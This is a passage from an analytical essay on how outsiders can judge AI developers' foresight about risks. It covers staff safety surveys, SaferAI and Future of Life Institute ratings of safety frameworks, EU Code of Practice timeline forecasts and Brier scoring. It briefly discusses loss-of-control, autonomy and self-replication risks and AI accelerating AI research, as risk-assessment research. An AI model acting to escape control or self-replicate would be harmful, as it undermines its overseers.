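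The nuclear study had better outcome data. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with 11 performance measures, collected by the regulator and the industry's own safety institute. Sites with higher scores did significantly better on six of the 11 measures in the year of the survey and on seven the following year. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, meaning that higher culture scores went with fewer problems. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 comparisons, and they found 13. Some of the measures overlap, though, so the 13 results are not independent.

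Several of the measures also overlap with the survey. When inspectors find a deficiency, they can attribute it to underlying causes such as poor problem-solving, and the regulator designed those categories to capture something like safety culture. These measures may therefore show only that staff and inspectors held the same opinion. The physical measures are more convincing. Lower-scoring sites had more chemical impurities in their systems a year later (−0.45), lost more power production to unplanned events (−0.31) and had more unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns (−0.27).

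The rate of accidents to workers was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. The correlation was 0.01 in the first year and −0.25 in the second, which just missed significance. This kind of rate was a poor guide to the state of the plant here, as it was at Texas City, where BP's executives relied on it.

Staff gave their highest ratings, an average of 6.54 out of 7, to statements about their own responsibility for safety, such as their duty to raise concerns. These ratings had little connection with how the plants performed. Ratings of whether colleagues question things and report problems promptly were much more closely related to performance. Where staff rated this questioning attitude low, more people took safety concerns to the regulator, both in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and in the next (−0.48).

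### Does the climate cause the injuries or the injuries the climate?

Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the second year's results for how well each plant was already doing. A plant with worn-out equipment might have three emergency shutdowns in the spring, receive poor ratings from its staff in June, and have two more shutdowns the next year because of the same equipment. The survey would appear to have predicted the later shutdowns, but anyone could have predicted them from the earlier ones.

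Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, sorted earlier studies of workplace injuries by whether researchers measured a group's safety climate before or after the injuries. When the climate measurement came first, the correlation was −0.24, based on 11 results with a combined sample of 448. When the injuries came first, it was −0.29, based on 10 results with a combined sample of 251. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. Influence in both directions is plausible, since people take more care where managers reward it, and people who have seen a colleague get hurt think less of the company's safety.

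A correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. The correlation varied widely between settings, and Beus and colleagues' estimated range for it includes zero. The survey predicted injuries less well when they were counted over a longer period, but the effect of past injuries on opinion did not weaken.

Employees' view of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only dimension whose estimated range excluded zero. Their opinion of the company's safety procedures had no clear relationship with later injuries, and the small correlation was in the unexpected direction, with better opinions going with more injuries. The result for procedures comes from only four studies, so it shouldn't count for much, but it gives some reason for caution about judging a developer mainly by its written procedures.

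### Surveying an AI developer

The case for asking many people applies to AI developers almost unchanged. An engineer may have watched managers overrule an evaluation team, which the company's Hiroshima report is unlikely to mention. The Future of Life Institute, however, surveys the companies rather than individual staff. Choosing staff at random from a full list, as in the nuclear survey, would stop a developer from nominating its most contented employees. Staff who own shares in the company would still have a reason to rate it favorably.

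The same lessons about wording apply to surveys at AI developers, which should ask what colleagues and managers do, for instance whether the team finds out why an evaluation gave a strange result before releasing the model. If asked whether they personally feel responsible for safety, most people would probably choose the highest rating. Surveys also shouldn't ask staff how dangerous they think AI is. Beus and colleagues found that many safety-climate surveys included questions about how risky the job was, which inflated the correlation with past injuries without measuring the organisation's practices. Similarly, whether AI researchers expect a catastrophe may not reflect how careful their company is.

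The evidence that staff surveys predict harm applies much less well to catastrophic risks, because it comes from small, frequent harms. Nurses can judge how their unit handles medication errors because they see errors, but nobody at an AI developer has seen how the company handles a catastrophe. Few employees may know enough about pathogens or cyberattacks to judge the quality of the testing. Even for ordinary injuries, there is less evidence about the more severe ones. In the two studies that counted only injuries needing more than first aid, the correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.08. Their combined sample was 50, so the result is compatible with a moderate effect or with none.

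The reverse effect, of injuries on safety climate, is more troubling. If accidents lower people's opinion of their company's safety, years without an accident probably raise it. Staff at a developer that has been lucky so far could sincerely rate it highly, and the survey results would then reflect luck, as a clean record can. Opinions about how management treats warnings should be less affected, because warnings occur whether or not a disaster follows.

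There are also too few AI companies for a similar study. Morrow and colleagues could compare 63 nuclear sites that all reported to the same regulator in the same form. With six frontier developers, a correlation between survey scores and later performance would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, which is nearly twice the strongest correlation the nuclear study found for the overall score. Researchers would need about 85 data points to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30.

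Vogus and Sutcliffe measured individual nursing units because safety habits differed between units of the same hospital. Those habits probably also differ between an AI developer's evaluation, security and product teams. Researchers could survey 85 or more teams across several developers, then count small failures over the next six months, such as a broken test or a safeguard that failed soon after release. They would have to find these failures without relying on the teams to report them, because otherwise the most honest teams would look worst.

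## Ratings based on published documents

Several groups have scored developers' published safety frameworks. Unlike a staff survey, this does not require the developer's cooperation. The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, the risk-management group where Stelling and colleagues work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of evidence, as does Zach Stein-Perlman in the scorecard AI Lab Watch.

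### How a framework becomes a percentage

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They gave no credit for anything the companies had published elsewhere. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and model cards, but large companies publish more of these than small ones, and a paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic researchers described open-ended red teaming in 2022. If a company's current framework doesn't mention a practice like that, raters can't tell whether the company still does it.

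The raters marked developers against a standard that Campos and colleagues adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Under this standard, a developer should start from published lists of AI risks, leaving out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. It should also search for unknown risks and model how harm could happen. It should set a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it will accept, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It should then derive paired thresholds from that tolerance. Finally, it should make a named person responsible for each risk, have its board oversee management's decisions, and set up an independent audit function.

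Stelling and colleagues broke this scheme into 65 criteria in four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance), each worth a quarter of the total. Every criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the topic, 25% for partial coverage with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps.

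The criteria also have weights within each dimension. For risk identification, the formula is

identification = 0.4 × known risks + 0.2 × unknown risks + 0.4 × risk modelling

OpenAI scored 63% for its coverage of known risks, 0% for finding unknown ones and 18% for risk modelling, which together give it 32% for this dimension. It scored 28%, 38% and 35% in the other three dimensions, and its overall score is the average of the four, 33%.

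A change in wording can lower a company's rating. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through red teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0 it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the company's score for monitoring its safeguards fell. The raters reasoned that a framework should settle what a company will do before a risk appears, while outsiders can still examine the plan, and that "may" leaves this largely unsettled.

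Scoring "will" above "may" is sensible, but it means that a careful company that writes "may" because it doesn't yet know which safeguard will work gets a lower score than a careless one that writes "will". California's fines for companies that violate their own frameworks also give every company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may". Scores could therefore fall across the industry even if the companies don't change what they do.

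One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores. The team published its reasoning for every score, so a company that disagrees with its score can see which sentence lowered it. The reasoning runs to more than 100,000 words, while the frameworks total little more than 100 pages.

### Low scores and a modest ceiling

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions.

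A typical company could score much higher by adopting measures already in other companies' published policies. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing framework on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. They admit that the standard is an aspiration, and that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop such practices.

The 51% is probably a little too high, because it takes the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so a score that is too generous to one company can raise it. Some of the best scores also come from companies with less at stake. A company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Naver, a South Korean company with an overall score of 10%, scored 90% for how often it promises to test its models and 90% for board oversight. Stelling and colleagues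 suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The raters disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. They were not necessarily biased, since a framework written with help from people who believe in these principles ought to follow them. But a company can raise its score by learning how SaferAI thinks.

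Companies have more room to improve in governance, where the median was 20% and the best-of-everything score was 75%, than in risk analysis and evaluation, where the figures were 17% and 28%. The raters' explanation is that companies can borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking, but perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a numerical tolerance for the risks of frontier AI. If so, the state of the science partly explains the low scores in analysis but not those in governance, which reflect companies' choices.

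Averaging the four dimensions also hides how uneven a company's scores can be. xAI set out in five concrete steps how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which the raters considered the leading practice in the industry. Yet it scored 5% for risk treatment, partly because it described almost no security measures. If only the weakest dimension counted, as only the weakest step does in Rohrbeck and Kum's maturity model, xAI would tie with Cohere for last place, and OpenAI would lead with 28%, ahead of Anthropic with 21%.

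### Looking for risks that are on no list

Of the 65 criteria, those about unknown risks matter most for assessing how well a developer anticipates risks. To do well on them, a developer has to commit to having both its own staff and outsiders search, before release, for new kinds of danger or new routes to familiar ones. It also has to explain why the searchers have enough expertise, time and access to the model. Campos and colleagues add that findings should go through several rounds of triage, so that only the serious ones reach the risk modellers. This would also limit false alarms.

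No developer scored above 10%. Nine of the twelve scored zero in the detailed results (eight according to the paper's text). The table shows selected companies' scores on the three parts of risk identification.

| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
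| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% |

Amazon earned the top score, 10%, for saying that its red teamers are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The raters scored this remark low because it praises the red teamers more than it describes a plan to look for anything.

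A company that wanted a higher rating could borrow wording from the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It described a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. OpenAI later removed the passage, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company would have scored higher with it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also stopped the work.

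All these zeros make surprisingly little difference to the totals. The search for unknown risks is worth 20% of one dimension, and the dimension is worth 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

The process for finding unknown risks counts for 5% of the score, so a developer that excelled at everything else would score 95% even if it never looked beyond its own list of risks. A perfect process for finding unknown risks would, by itself, leave a developer in last place, behind Cohere.

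A few other criteria also reward foresight, but they carry even less weight. Finding new risks after a model's release and acting on them is worth 1.25% of the total. Using red-teaming results in risk models is worth 0.6%. Watching for changes outside the company, such as criminals becoming more capable, is worth about 0.5%, although it is the scheme's closest equivalent to horizon scanning. Together with the search before release, these criteria make up about 7.3% of the total.

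Meta did best on finding risks after release. It described periodic workshops with experts and was willing to add "entirely new risk domains" to its list. But its process begins only when a model can enable a threat scenario from start to finish, so a model that did nine-tenths of the work might never trigger it. The workshops account for only about one of Meta's 21 points.

Two other promising practices are rated as part of risk culture, under a criterion worth 0.8% of the total. xAI wrote that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, and NVIDIA wrote that it interviews its engineering teams to catch early warning signs. Both are ways of noticing risks, and they resemble the staff surveys that worked reasonably well in hospitals and nuclear plants.

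Outsiders might find and report what a developer's own testers miss, if the developer lets them. Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress such findings. None of the twelve developers made this promise, so all scored 0% on it.

Giving the search for unknown risks more weight would do little to separate the companies. If it made up half of the total, with the other criteria shrunk in proportion, Anthropic's score would fall from 34% to about 18% and Amazon's from 18% to about 14%, and the top three would stay in the same order. A criterion that almost every company fails is useful for judging the industry but not much help in deciding which developer to trust. Even a company that copied every best practice, and so scored 51% overall, would get only 10% for finding unknown risks.

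### Cohere's reason for leaving out autonomy

Most companies that leave a risk out of their frameworks give no explanation, and five of the twelve scored 0% for justifying their exclusions. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, does explain why it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, self-replication, and autonomy (a model's ability to do things such as research without human direction). In the passage Stelling and colleagues quote, Cohere says that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are still immature and often lack a clear theory of how the harm would come about. It similarly says that research on biological weapons covers access to information but not the other steps to an attack. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

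Much of Cohere's argument is fair. Campos and colleagues also demand a complete chain of steps, and a company that tracked every imaginable danger would probably track none of them well. But Cohere treats immature research as a reason to leave a risk out, and the lack of good studies is hardly evidence that a danger is small if nobody has studied it properly. Under the standard SaferAI uses, immature research is a reason to keep a risk on the list, because a company may leave one out only when scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply.

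If the framework could include a risk only after someone had learned to measure it, anticipating risks would be nearly impossible, because for some risks the first convincing measurement may be an accident.

Cohere excluded autonomy based on the state of the research, and the raters object that it didn't explain what would change its mind. A better argument would have been that its models are too weak to act on their own for long, if that is true. Even SaferAI's standard might allow that exclusion, which would be easy to check and would no longer apply once the models improved. Cohere could also have named a test result that would put autonomy back on the list, giving outsiders a prediction to hold it to.

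Cohere's rule for launching models has the same weakness. Cohere considers a new model acceptable if tests show no significant decline from the previous version. But a new model could be more dangerous without declining on any test of refusals, if it refuses dangerous requests as often as the old one but gives far more competent help when it doesn't refuse.

The scores don't reflect much of this. Cohere got 10% for justifying its exclusions, the same as Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. It got 75% for ranking risks by severity and likelihood, the best score of the twelve, though its own rule keeps the list of risks short.

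### Letter grades from seven reviewers

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Its approach is almost the opposite of SaferAI's, since only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The others cover topics such as tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarking, whistleblower protection and military use of AI. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, including published material and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

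Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A to F in six domains. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other three companies failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers companies' strategies for keeping highly advanced AI under control. This is the domain closest to long-range foresight. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in it, a D+.

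Fixed criteria can miss something important that nobody thought of when writing them, and reviewers who are free to use their own judgment can take it into account. But readers can't see how those reviewers reached their grades. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far its seven reviewers agreed, though they can for the nurses in Vogus and Sutcliffe's study. A reader who cares only about foresight also can't recalculate the result with different weights, which takes a few minutes with SaferAI's scores.

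Small changes in letter grades deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and all 42 grades counted equally, raising four of them one step each would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grade, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. An answer can also fill a gap that would otherwise look like a failing, for instance when a company has a whistleblowing policy but hasn't published it. In addition, taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The index therefore partly measures how open a company is with its graders, which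 is different from how well it notices danger.

### Where the rankings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
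| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

The overall rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, depends on the difference d between each company's two ranks:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

There are 120 ways to rank five companies, and only five of those rankings would agree this well with a given order, so agreement this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

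The agreement between the two ratings is much weaker confirmation than it looks, because they are not independent. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. SaferAI's four dimensions have the same names in the same order, which suggests that the index's scheme came from SaferAI. Both groups also relied heavily on what the companies had published, so misleading documents could have misled both in the same way. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. This happened after SaferAI had finished scoring but before evidence collection for the index ended, so the fact that Anthropic came first in both ratings counts slightly in favour of the agreement.

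The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is more informative. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives them 20% and 21%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They explain that Meta's framework has firmer commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The other raters also count safety research and model cards, which favours Google DeepMind.

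The index's grades by domain support this explanation. Google DeepMind is only one step ahead of Meta on safety frameworks, the domain most like SaferAI's rating. It is three steps ahead on risk assessment (C+ against D+) and four steps ahead on information sharing. The raters are apparently measuring different things, so their ratings can differ without any of them being wrong.

This comparison does little to show which of the two companies would notice a new danger first. Meta is ahead in what it promises to look for, Google DeepMind is ahead in the testing it has done, and either could matter more. The one-point gap in SaferAI's totals is too small to be meaningful. If Google DeepMind had scored 25% for partially addressing the search for unknown risks, it would have gained 1.25 points, about enough to overtake Meta.

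### Promises, practice and quality

A framework's score reflects what a company promises to do, and the company's practice can be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation, but say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly anyway. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

This answer works well for a regulator who wants to hold a company to its published commitments. It works less well for someone trying to predict what the company will do, because a thin document from a careful company would mislead them. xAI's record also shows how easily a company can change the text to fit its product. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework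 without the thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's index partly avoids the problem. In its risk assessment domain, reviewers judge the tests that companies have run on their current flagship models and disregard the companies' stated plans. The index also reports that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice. Judging tests is an improvement, but the results in a model card usually come from the company, which also chose the tests.

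A second objection is that the raters check whether a process exists but not whether it works. OpenAI scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, although its leadership can make decisions without the committee, a power the index recommends removing. Anthropic scored 75% for involving external auditors, though it has them review only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. BP would have done well on criteria like these because it audited its Texas City refinery.

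Stelling and colleagues reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work in practice, and they have neither. That is true, and it limits any rating based on published documents. A zero is therefore more informative than a high mark. A reader can confirm from the framework that a company has published no commitment to look for unknown risks, but even an excellent published commitment would not show whether the company was looking for them.

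The scores also involve judgment. The raters discussed their differences until few were left, which may well have improved the scores, but it removed disagreement without measuring it. One hint of its size is that the paper gives G42's score for internal audit as 10%, 25% and 50% in different places. That criterion is worth 2.5% of the total, so the difference between 10% and 50% changes the total by one percentage point. Anthropic and OpenAI are also one point apart, as are Meta and Google DeepMind. Readers can safely ignore gaps that small, but not the gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8%.

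Both objections leave open whether companies with better frameworks anticipate more risks. Stelling and colleagues assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, but they don't test it. Researchers could check whether developers with higher scores for risk identification discover more of their models' dangerous capabilities before release. With twelve companies, they could detect only a very strong relationship. They can't test the score for unknown risks this way until some developer scores above 10%.

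## Developers' forecasts compared with what happened

Outsiders can't learn from ratings of published frameworks whether a developer's methods work, but a dated forecast gives them one way to find out. If a developer writes in January that there is a 20% chance of its models reaching a certain level of danger by December, anyone who saw the estimate can compare it with what happened. They don't need to know the reasoning behind the estimate, and careful drafting won't make the forecast more accurate. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for estimates of roughly this kind from developers.

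### What the Code of Practice asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code's safety chapter applies only to companies whose models could pose risks on a very large scale. Each must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

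For each of these risks, Measure 4.1 requires a company to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If its models have reached at most tier 2 for cyberattacks, for example, it must estimate when one will first reach tier 3. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

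Other provisions supply material for these estimates. Measure 3.1 requires companies to gather information about each risk from sources other than the model. It lists reviews of past incidents (point 5) and forecasts of trends such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency (point 6) only as examples, so a company could use literature reviews and interviews instead. Measure 3.5 requires companies to make their best efforts to collect information for the timeline estimates by monitoring models after release. Commitment 9 requires companies to track and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

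The Code also gives companies a reason to check their old estimates. Under Measure 4.1, a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must add a safety margin for uncertainty, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" is one example of what to consider when setting it. A company whose models have repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected should therefore use a larger margin. Under Measure 4.2, a company that can foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must take measures before it proceeds.

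Companies must number and date each version of their framework and explain what they changed, so over a few years the EU's AI Office should have a series of dated, unredacted estimates from each company. The public will see a summary at most, because Measure 10.2 requires publication only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information.

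### What outsiders can see

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the EU, defines three tiers for cyberattacks. At Tier 2, a model gives small organisations substantial help by removing obstacles to larger attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. At Tier 3, a model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The summary does not estimate when OpenAI's models will move from one tier to the next, so outsiders have no forecast to compare with what happened. The full version for the AI Office may include an estimate.

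METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a scoreable estimate needs very little text. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it as a template for developers. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within a certain number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time this will take. A model reaches the sample tier for cyberattacks by solving, with 50% reliability, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours, so two people with the same model and the same test would probably agree on whether it had reached that tier.

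Suppose a developer fills in 6, 14 and 30 months, meaning it believes there is a 10% chance of crossing the tier within 6 months and a 90% chance within 30. Over many such estimates, about 80% of the crossings should fall between the first and last dates. If half come before the first date, the developer regularly underestimates how fast its models are improving.

### The Brier score

When a forecast gives a single probability, forecasters usually grade it with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

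score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that a model will cross a tier within a year, and an outsider gives 60%. If a model crosses the tier, the developer scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the outsider scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If no model does, the developer scores 0.04 and the outsider 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a developer whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

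The score rewards honesty. If p is the probability that a forecaster really believes and q is the one it states, the score it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. But the reward is small. A developer that believes 40% can expect a score of 0.24 if it says so and 0.28 if it says 20%. If the higher figure would bring questions from regulators and expensive safeguards, a difference of 0.04 is unlikely to deter it.

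Luck also strongly affects how a single forecast scores. If the true chance of a crossing was 30%, the developer's 20% was the better estimate, but the outsider would still score better three times out of ten.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that two forecasters' average scores really differ by 0.05, and that the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.3. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.3/√n. For 0.05 to equal two standard errors,

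n = (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 144

Even with 144 resolved forecasts, the observed difference would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 290 forecasts.

A developer that makes one estimate a year for each of the Code's four risks would take 36 years to make 144 estimates. Six developers could together make that many in six years, which would at least allow a comparison between developers as a group and outsiders. But the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because a new training method that spreads through the industry can move several companies across several tiers in the same year. If the 24 outcomes in a year have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and collecting the equivalent of 144 would take 20 years.

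A consistent bias shows up sooner. If a developer keeps forecasting a 20% chance that a model will cross the tier, and 40% of its models do, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 24 independent forecasts. Developers could also forecast outcomes that occur more often, such as a new model's score on each test for dangerous capabilities. Fifteen tests on each of ten models would give 150 results, though these would be correlated too. Accurate forecasts would show that the developer understands how its models are improving, but would be much weaker evidence that it understands what people could do with them.

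The Code allows companies to use forecasts made jointly with other developers. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discussed combining their estimates at its meeting on 27 March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a later meeting, on 17 July, about monitoring models after release and about clauses that let a developer go further if a competitor releases something unsafe. The summary mentions no further work on joint forecasts.

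Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. The average of 20% and 60% is 40%, which scores 0.36 if the model crosses the tier, whereas the two separate forecasts score 0.40 on average (lower is better). But if six companies all submit the same combined estimate, they will all get the same score, which won't show which of them anticipated the danger. The AI Office would need the estimate each company made before averaging.

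### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" under the cybersecurity thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, and on 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Early warning therefore matters more for Critical, because a company that discovers in its final tests that a model has reached this threshold may already have done much of the development without the required safeguards.

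In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the policy, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have "lead times on safety and security measures". In December 2025, it warned publicly in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. About two months later, OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had reached that level.

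That was useful to anyone defending a network, but it can't be scored because "could" doesn't give a probability. If OpenAI meant a 90% chance of a crossing by the end of February, its forecast would score an excellent 0.01, but if it meant 30%, the score would be 0.49, which is worse than a coin flip.

The most informative forecast for the Critical threshold would be what OpenAI expected in February. Tiers 2 and 3 in its EU summary closely resemble High and Critical, so if OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office should have an estimate of when a model would pass Tier 2. The gap between the two designations turned out to be about seven months. If OpenAI had given percentiles of 12, 24 and 48 months in February, this would be evidence of poor foresight, because the crossing came before even the earliest of them. If it had given 4, 8 and 18 months, the forecast was nearly right, which would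 be evidence of good foresight.

### Outside experts as a yardstick

A developer may score badly because it forecasts badly or because the question was hard. Comparing its score with those of outsiders who answered the same question helps to distinguish these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

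In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where lower is better. A developer that had forecast 20% would have scored better than both groups but would still have thought the result unlikely. Beating the experts is therefore weak evidence of foresight, especially for a developer that can see its own unreleased models.

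*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a newer example. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR then examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

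The two figures measure slightly different things, since METR's also includes causes other than AI. But if AI accounts for more than half of a 100% increase in pace, then AI alone raised the pace by over 50%, well above the 30% at the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's estimate has a wide range, however, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Greenblatt could still have been right if the true figure is near the bottom of it.

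### Betting inside the company

Many employees at a developer know something relevant but have no say in the official estimate. Some companies have collected this knowledge with internal prediction markets, where employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 30%.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. At all three, the markets forecast more accurately than the company's own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. For yes-or-no questions, the mean squared error is the average Brier score. A 25% reduction in a score of 0.20 would be 0.05, a difference that takes 144 forecasts to detect.

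Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, though such errors generally shrank over time. Optimistic staff at an AI developer might expect new capabilities too early, which would do little harm as a warning, but they might also expect safeguards to be ready too early, which could do a lot of harm. A developer might therefore learn more from a market on whether outside testers will break a safeguard before launch than from one on risk tiers. If the price implied an 80% chance of failure nine days before launch, executives could not easily claim that they had not been warned.

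AI developers might launch a system even after forecasting that it could cause a catastrophe. BP's safety plan for Texas City contained a dated, specific and correct warning of a death, but the warning did not prevent the explosion.

### Developers as their own referees

Developers both define the tiers and decide when a model has reached them. Stelling and colleagues point out that many thresholds use subjective words without measurable conditions. OpenAI's decision is informed by test results but also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two honest people could reach different conclusions about the same model.

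One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet it is to make as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It told prospective investors in a filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in another on 10 November that it had met it.

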